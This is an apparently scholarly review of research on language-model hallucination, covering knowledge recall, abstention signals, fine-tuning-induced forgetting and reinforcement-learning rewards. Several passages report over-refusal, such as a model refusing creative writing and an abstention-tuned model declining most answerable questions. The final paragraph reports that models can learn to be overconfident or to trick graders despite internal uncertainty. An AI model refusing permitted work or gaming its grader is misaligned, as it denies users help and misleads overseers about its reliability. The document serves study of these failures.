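Zorik Gekhman and Eran Ofek co-wrote *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, *Inside-Out* and *Thinking to Recall*, so the three papers don't independently confirm one another. But they use different methods and models, which makes a shared artefact less likely.

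### Holding the facts and following a shortcut

A model can recall each relevant fact separately but fail to use them together. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues paired scientists with similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a model might have to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the important modern physicist who did not come up with special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may make the model more likely to choose Einstein.

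The researchers tested 2,925 such questions with only the two names supplied. They also asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist.

| Model | Wrong answers, low / high reasoning | Share of those errors with both facts known, low / high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% / 6.2% | 61% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% / 10.6% | 55% / 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% / 3.1% | 78% / 80% |
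| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% / 10.3% | 58% / 53% |

(For DeepSeek, "low" and "high" are its non-reasoning and reasoning versions.)

In between a third and four fifths of the errors, then, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Missing knowledge still mattered a lot, since GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort erred on 6% of the questions where it knew both facts and on 37% of the others. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, so the difficulty lies in using the facts from memory. Gemini's low error rate may not be fully reliable because Gemini helped write the questions.

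Hu and colleagues explain the errors by frequency. In their model of inference, a prompt activates a correct path and a shortcut, each consisting of a cue and the task that the cue suggests. The odds in favour of the shortcut answer are then roughly at least

π(shortcut) / π(correct),

where π is how often the cue and task occur together in pretraining. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two paths. That assumption does much of the work, since the whole purpose of the decisive fact is to shift the balance. The researchers also could not measure the frequencies, because the companies keep their training data private.

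In the paper's own check, every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, that models just pick the more famous name. If models do use a shortcut, it must rely on specific associations, such as one between a person and a prize. The experiment forced a choice between two names, so it shows that models can fail to use facts they know, but not how often this happens when people ask open questions.

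A second set of 500 questions covered everyday situations. In one, someone wants to take a car to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking. Error rates on these questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations, though most are reasoning errors by the definition used here.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model that cannot produce a fact should decline to answer, and some models contain internal signals that could help them do so. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details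 right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong.

Some features activated almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features worked for all four categories. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The features also marked "Yellow Submarine" as a known song and "Turquoise Submarine" as an unknown one. The clearest features were in the middle layers of the network.

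Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by altering them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly every time, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature had a weaker effect on average, but in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The larger Gemma and the Llama model showed similar but weaker effects.

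The researchers had found the features in the base model, before any chat training, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. The "unknown" feature also reduces attention to the name in the later parts of the network that normally fetch the details, so the signal affects recall as well as whether the model answers.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in a production Claude model, which Willison (2025) identifies as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic found it by following the intermediate steps between a prompt and a reply. The model declines to answer by default. When a question concerns something familiar, features for known things suppress that default and the model answers.

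A model can recognize a person's name without knowing what that person wrote. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes how recognition can then switch off the model's refusal to answer, even though it has no reliable answer to give. ht0324's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a review of one of the papers, gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of a name familiar enough to do this.

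A model may also have an internal signal that could guide when to abstain, yet not use it. A forum post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will abstain. Like the feature experiments, this result comes from a model far smaller than today's leading models.

### Obscure items are riskier than invented ones

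If familiarity switches off refusal, a model should hallucinate more about a slightly familiar name than about a completely unknown one. Fan and colleagues found that pattern in an experiment separate from their main benchmark of long conversations. They wrote 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Two groups covered real but obscure works by little-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Two more used the same question templates for artworks and papers that the researchers had made up. The other three covered extremely obscure or fabricated facts in geography, history and science.

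In both art and research, models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. Bang and colleagues had also found that models could often identify entities that do not exist. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves a slight trace. A guess about a real item also has some chance of being right, so a model that has learned to guess when it might succeed will answer.

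This fits the familiarity account, but nobody examined the internal workings of these models. The made-up titles may instead have sounded wrong in some way. The direct comparison used 200 questions, enough to show a large difference but not to choose between explanations. A developer who tests a model only with imaginary people and papers may conclude that it recognizes its limits, when its worst errors concern real things that rarely appeared in its training data.

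### Can a model find its own knowledge boundary?

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that familiarity or any other internal signal will be good enough to separate what a model knows from what it doesn't. They argue that models have become more factual mainly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at making this distinction, which they conjecture may be fundamentally hard. They propose that models should express their doubts in words rather than choose between answering without qualification and not answering.

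Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 60%, and 60% of its answers are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. That requires discrimination, which means correct answers must get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when the scores separate right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 when they separate them perfectly.

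In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 is wrong 25% of the time when it answers everything. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it must give up 52% of its correct answers, which leaves about 36 of the original 75 per 100 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They call this loss the utility tax and say that developers are often unwilling to accept it.

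They also plotted published results on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The more reliable models often declined to answer and gave fewer correct answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors.

Much of this evidence is old for this field. The plotted results date from 2025, and some of the AUROC figures come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Since then, two versions of Gemini 4 have scored a 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so at least one developer now offers models that rarely guess when they lack the answer.

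That undercuts the claim about developers' reluctance, but it does not settle whether the tax exists. Imagine a model that could answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It might get all 600 right, get 16 wrong and skip 384, for a hallucination rate of 16/400, or 4%. Or it might abstain so readily that it gets 300 right, gets 28 wrong and skips 672, for a rate of 28/700, which is also 4%. In the first case it has found its knowledge boundary almost exactly, while in the second it has failed to give half the correct answers it could have given. Only accuracy distinguishes the two cases, and ideally we would also have the same model's accuracy when it has to answer every question. A model that combined very low guessing with accuracy close to that forced-answer score would be strong evidence against the conjecture that good discrimination is out of reach.

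### Putting doubt into words

Yona and colleagues recommend "faithful uncertainty", in which the wording of an answer matches the model's internal confidence. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. If a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right, abstaining removes the errors but also the larger number of correct answers. If the model hedges instead, the reader gets all the answers and knows to check them.

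Expressing its own uncertainty may be easier for a model than judging truth, because it has to match its words to its own state rather than to the world. Hedging every sentence would not count, since readers could not tell which claims were doubtful. Yona and colleagues respond to the complaint that users like decisive answers by pointing out that a model can mark just the doubtful date or line of code.

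They acknowledge that, under this definition, a model that would give the same wrong answer every time may still express confidence in it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how models monitor themselves, cites work that found high-certainty hallucinations across models and tasks. Hu and colleagues ran standard uncertainty detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to their scientist questions and obtained AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58, barely better than chance, so wording that matched the model's uncertainty would have given readers little warning of its errors.

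Some researchers expect better probes to find a more reliable signal of truth inside the network. *Inside-Out* offers some support, since its probe detected correct answers that the model never wrote. But the probe recovered only a small part of the available gain. Yona and colleagues also doubt that a single signal of truth covers the whole range of rare facts. A probe that works well for record labels may fail on protein structures.

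Expressing doubt is still useful in the many cases where a model's answers vary, and current models could do it better, since they tend to sound more certain than they are. Training them to do so is difficult because developers usually teach a new style of answer with fixed examples, but whether "I'm not sure" is the right reply depends on what the particular model has learned at that point. An example that teaches a model to express doubt about a fact it has learned, or to state one it hasn't, makes its wording a less faithful reflection of its confidence.

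## Why supervised fine-tuning brings false answers back

Supervised fine-tuning examples contain facts as well as a style of answering. People or other models write the target answers, usually without information about what the model being trained has already learned, so some of the facts will be new to it. Researchers had long suspected that training on these new facts encourages hallucination, because it trains the model to give answers for which it has no basis.

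Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with closed-book questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model knew, they first asked it each question in ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups.

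| Group | What the model answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer right in every prompt | Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right in some prompts | The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but some sampled answers are | Scott McGrew is a journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | Benedict is in Hubbard County | 36% |

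Next they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, usually after five to ten epochs (passes through the data), the Unknown examples did almost no harm. Removing them made little difference. But after 50 epochs the model had memorized everything, and the more Unknown facts it had been given, the worse it did on the test.

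A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

where *K* and *U* are the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. With a set that is half known and half Unknown, the formula gives about 41% when the model has learned only the known half, and about 36% when it has learned everything.

The losses extended to HighlyKnown facts. After training on Unknown facts alone, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at the early stopping point but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training only on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training only on HighlyKnown ones. The model trained on MaybeKnown facts answered 69.9% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on HighlyKnown facts, and did almost as well on HighlyKnown questions. Developers who filter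 training data should therefore remove Unknown facts but keep MaybeKnown ones.

The damage also reached seven kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could lead to wrong answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis. They note that Meta kept the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

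### Factual forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment and reached a different explanation. Zorik Gekhman worked on both papers. They use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They call the underlying process factual forgetting, which is the clearer name because their tests count lost answers and don't measure whether a model admits ignorance.

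Most of their experiments use Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the Unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%, which shows that the new facts caused the loss, rather than fine-tuning itself.

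Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost 11–12 points on HighlyKnown facts and 18–19 on MaybeKnown ones.

Training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 16% to 4–5%, whereas the mixed training left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on facts the model recalls easily may make its weaker knowledge harder to recall.

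### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible causes, each of which predicts a different pattern of damage.

- **A learned habit of always answering.** Every training example rewards an answer, so the model comes to answer whether or not it has a basis. New facts should then do similar damage whatever names they contain.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts push out old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.
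- **Interference between similar names.** The network represents similar things in similar ways, so a change to one disturbs its neighbours. The damage should be concentrated on facts whose subjects resemble the new ones.

To separate them, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question was always which country the place is in, and the number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million. The model learned all of them in every version.

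Fine-tuning on a million name-like entries lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while fine-tuning on random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference. A million name-like entries still lowered the score by 38–41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

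The result counts against the capacity explanation, because a million random strings presumably take up at least as much room as a million pronounceable ones. It is weaker evidence against the habit explanation. Loc_fcfb46ee looks nothing like a city name, so the model may have learned to guess about identifiers without changing how it treats cities. The result rules out a habit that covers all questions equally, but a habit that extends to similar-looking names would produce the same pattern as interference. The researchers also tested only facts that the model had known, so they could not have noticed if it had become less willing to say "I don't know".

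In a second experiment, the researchers varied the resemblance in steps by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like entry with pieces of random identifiers. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
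| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity figure is the cosine of the angle between the network's internal vectors for the two names. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Kaplan and colleagues measured it before any fine-tuning, so it predicted which set of names would do the most damage.

They also tracked how far the vectors for untouched places moved during training. With both name-like entries and identifiers, the vectors shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, while the model was learning the format. The shift then stopped growing with identifiers but reached about 11% with name-like entries. This is some of the best evidence for interference, since a change in willingness to answer would not obviously move the model's representation of an untouched place such as Milan.

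### How Bergadena can displace Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network might store facts. Each subject has a vector called a key, *k*, and each answer has an output vector, *u*. The memory *W* is the sum of all stored pairs:

*W* = Σ *u*(answer) *k*(subject)ᵀ.

When asked which country Milan is in, the model computes a score *u*(*y*)ᵀ *W* *k*(Milan) for every country *y* and outputs the country with the highest score. Before fine-tuning, that country is Italy.

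A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" writes a new pair into the same memory. It changes the score of country *y* for Milan by

*η* × ⟨*u*(*y*), *u*(Greece) − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*(Bergadena), *k*(Milan)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *ū* is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to each country. The middle factor pushes towards Greece, equally hard for every stored place. The last factor is the overlap between the two names' keys, which determines how much of the push reaches Milan. Bergadena's key overlaps a lot with Milan's, so enough steps on Bergadena can make the model rank Greece above Italy for Milan. A step on Loc_fcfb46ee pushes just as hard but has little effect on Milan, because their keys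 overlap little.

With many new facts, the pushes go towards different countries and partly cancel out. What remains is a random disturbance, whose size depends on *S*, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new names. The chance of forgetting Milan is then roughly

*g*( *m* / (*η* √(*S*/*d*)) ),

where *m* is Italy's lead over the next country before fine-tuning, *d* is the length of the vectors, and *g* is a function that decreases as its input grows. Forgetting is therefore more likely with more new facts, more similar names, a higher learning rate or a narrower lead. The effect of the lead agrees with the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts.

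The formula depends on several simplifications, such as holding the keys fixed, although they move in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and even those predictions can fail if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give an *S* of about 200,000, while 10,000 name-like entries with a similarity of 0.71 give about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they cause a drop of at most about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The raw similarities probably overstate the relevant overlap, because vectors inside a language model tend to share a large component whatever the input. The formula explains why similar names would interfere, but it isn't yet reliable enough to estimate how much a given dataset will make a model forget.

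### The wording of the question

Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model less accurate on known facts that resemble them in type, as well as those that resemble them in name. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, so they knew which facts were new to it. Fine-tuning on new facts of one type, such as subjects of study, cut accuracy on known facts of that type by more than half. The model also did worse on the other types and on real questions from Wikidata. A small batch of new facts reduced accuracy more when the training data contained no known facts of the same type.

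The researchers then varied the wording and the meaning of their reasoning tasks separately. After the model had learned new facts through one task, its accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Kaplan and colleagues used identical wording for Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, so wording cannot explain the difference between those two. Similarity in wording and similarity in meaning therefore both seem to matter.

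Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism a network uses to weigh earlier words when it produces the next one. Learning new facts reduced the weight the model gave to the person's name, and the larger the reduction, the more errors it made. But the lower weight cannot be the whole cause, because when the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers from changing, the model made fewer errors on the Wikidata questions even though the weight on names there dropped further.

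### Teaching new facts with less forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues' main repair is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one. They train for one epoch on known facts, so that the model learns the format, and save a copy as the "teacher". They then continue on the full mixture with the loss

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* × *L*(distillation).

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second is a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's next-token probabilities and the teacher's. The penalty's weight, *λ*, is 1 by default. A smaller weight allows more forgetting, and a larger one slows the learning of new facts.

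| Training method | Accuracy on untouched known facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | not taught |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, did best among several methods that limit changes to the weights, but it recovered only about 5 points.

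The associative memory suggests that self-distillation helps because it keeps the scores of competing answers stable, and the damage occurs in those scores. A limit on the weights restricts all changes alike, whether or not they affect those scores. Kaplan and colleagues tested this explanation with 10,000 name-like entries. When they applied the self-distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens, the loss was about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10 points, the same as with no penalty.

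Training only the attention layers leaves the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge, unchanged. The model still learned the question format but picked up only 1% of the new facts, and it avoided forgetting because it learned so few of them. This suits a developer who wants to teach only a style. It may be less dependable in larger models. The paper's appendix on the 7–8-billion-parameter models reports that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, and that only training a single part of it does. This conflicts with the 93.1% in the table, which comes from the 1.5B model, and the paper does not resolve the conflict.

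One simpler precaution is early stopping, which avoided most of the damage in the 2024 experiments, although the best stopping point may differ between tasks taught together. Another is to put known facts at the end of training, as Dang and colleagues did. When these facts made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. Using fewer examples may also help. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on closed-book questions than models fine-tuned on 240. Up to 90% of the weight changes did not improve the models' knowledge, and undoing such changes could improve their answers.

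### Ordinary instruction data

Developers seldom fine-tune on lists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated their test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only in passing. They measured quality by how often another model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to reference answers.

| Training method | Known facts still answered correctly | Preferred answers |
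|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from the base model, or about six of the 229 test questions, and each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. The loss looks larger when measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any run. On that measure, standard fine-tuning lost 7.4 points, self-distillation 1.7 and attention-only training 0.9. But standard fine-tuning reached that peak after three epochs, so stopping there would have preserved more facts than either of the other methods. The test supports the direction of the laboratory result but provides little evidence about its size.

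In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) changed the training data but not the training method. They started from 3,468 prompts and answers that volunteers had written for Open Assistant, an open chatbot project, and split each answer into separate claims. They asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, twice each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test. A stronger model then rewrote the answers without those claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

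The researchers trained one version of Qwen 3 4B on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. With the rewritten data, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, because the second version refused 252 of the requests, compared with 4 for the first. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The second version also refused some creative-writing tasks that needed no facts.

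In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same prompts and number of refusals in the training data and changed only how many of the factual claims were known to the model.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals, out of 500 biographies | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |

Half-known data was hardly better than wholly unknown data, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model learned to refuse often only when the other answers stayed within its knowledge. Training on answers that assert unknown facts apparently teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know. The habit explanation accounted poorly for forgetting, but it accounts much better for lost abstention. The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and the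 answers in the 0% set also contained fewer claims.

It is uncertain how much forgetting occurs in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues' models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and Dang and colleagues checked their key findings on models of up to 32 billion. The 7–8-billion-parameter models forgot somewhat less than the smallest one, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study in which forgetting during fine-tuning got worse with size. Kaplan and colleagues think that some of the forgotten facts may still be in the weights, with only recall impaired. Reasoning helps models recall stored facts, so a reasoning model might recover some of them, but none of the models in their experiments reasoned before answering.

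### Losing "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained tendency to decline questions it cannot answer. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) started with the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after checking that both abstained properly on unfamiliar material. They then fine-tuned the models on either invented facts or news from the first half of 2025, and tested them on unrelated questions the models had no way to answer.

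After standard fine-tuning of all the weights, human judges no longer found any proper admission of ignorance in either model's replies, whichever of three datasets it had been trained on. With LoRA, the rate of proper admissions was between 0 and 15%. In one example, the researchers asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The correct answer was Pope Francis, but he died after the model's training data ended. The original model said it was not aware of any such announcement. After LoRA training on unrelated facts, it answered "Ringo Starr's."

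Shen and colleagues prevent this with two measures. They freeze a random 80% of the weights. They also copy each training example with an invented name in place of the real one, and penalize the model if its response to the copy differs from the original model's. The model thus learns a fact about one person without extending it to others. With both measures, the models abstained on 95–100% of the unanswerable questions, while still learning almost all the new facts and answering 99% of ordinary factual questions correctly. On Llama, the abstention rate was 81% with freezing alone and 63% with the invented names alone.

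Those experiments taught the models entirely new material. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning did less harm when it used ordinary question sets, such as HotpotQA, whose general-knowledge questions each require several facts. They argue that a fine-tuned model can still detect gaps in its knowledge and has lost only the ability to express them.

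Their best evidence comes from probes of the network's activations. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The same probe still separated them well when applied to the fine-tuned model. Something similar happens with safety training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models' activations still indicated that a request was harmful after fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened the models' refusals.

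The second piece of evidence is less convincing. Shi and colleagues report that honesty rebounded after only 60 training updates on examples of saying "I don't know". They argue that this is too few for the model to have relearned its knowledge boundary. But they measure honesty partly with the F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. A model can score 67% by refusing every question on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

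A better check is the refusal gap, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. On FalseQA, the set of false-premise questions that the researchers used to track the rebound, full training on "I don't know" examples raised the F1 score from 56.5% to 68.6%, but the gap fell from 23.3 to 20.9 points. The model refused more often but was no better at choosing when to refuse. Part of the quick rebound may also have been an increase in refusals without better choices about when to refuse.

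Shi and colleagues' own repair did improve the model's choice of when to admit ignorance. They look for neurons that matter for admitting ignorance, matter little for the new task, and lie in the layers where fine-tuning changed such neurons most. They restore these neurons to their values from before fine-tuning, then adjust them to work with the rest of the network. The procedure needs 256 examples and alters 20% of the parameters. In a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, it raised the average refusal gap on five benchmarks from 31.1 to 42.6 points, while HotpotQA accuracy went from 30.65% to 30.30%. Overall, they report that it recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty.

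Shen and colleagues plotted Llama's final-layer activations and found that familiar and unfamiliar questions formed separate groups before fine-tuning but overlapped completely afterwards. This seems to contradict the claim that the internal signal survives, but the two findings may be compatible. A plot shows only a few of the thousands of directions in the activation space, so a trained probe can find a separation that the plot misses. The tests also differed. Questions with a false premise may still produce distinctive activations even if familiar and unfamiliar facts no longer do, and training a model to memorize wholly invented facts may damage the signal more than training it on HotpotQA does. The signal probably survives mild fine-tuning, but it may not survive every kind.

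If the ability to abstain does survive fine-tuning, a small intervention may be enough to restore its use. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports restoring abstention in reasoning models with a single unlabelled example. More extensive abstention training can make a model decline too many answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests how models answer questions using retrieved documents, includes a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned to abstain. This version correctly declined 89.7% of unanswerable questions, compared with 57.0% for the original model. However, it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones, and its answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%.

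## What reinforcement learning and reasoning do to abstention

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers, so they have to decide how many points to give "I don't know". The simplest reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

### A reward for right answers only

If the reward is one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.05 points on average.

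Many developers use GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, and a group of eight contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer or abstention has one of −0.58. If none of the eight answers is right, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training with this reward can therefore make abstention less likely but not more likely.

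Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two small open models this way on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Both stopped abstaining, and accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.0% to 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama had seldom abstained before training, so its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% of questions. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. The same reward can reduce or increase false answers, depending on how often the model abstained before training.

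### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) studied how this training affects models' responses to questions that have no answer. The researchers trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but all the problems were solvable, so that reply was never rewarded.

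The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of one set of word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused almost none of them. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The researchers had deleted the detail that the list starts at 1. The model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

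To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by removing a detail from solvable problems or making one vague. In a manual check of a sample, about 87% of its changes were sound.

| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
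| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, competition mathematics (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The 99% score is weaker evidence than the mathematics results. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would score 100%, whereas in mathematics the model still attempted most solvable problems. The right amount of unanswerable data also varies. With 10% unanswerable data, the smallest model refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and it needed 30% or more to learn to refuse reliably.

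### Rewards from human preferences

Many requests have no answer key, so developers also train on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and training favors the kind they choose. If raters like confident, detailed replies and don't check every fact, a fluent guess may beat "I don't know". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar risk with any fallible grader. Models may learn to be overconfident or to trick the grader, even when their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty, because they earn a high reward when they succeed.

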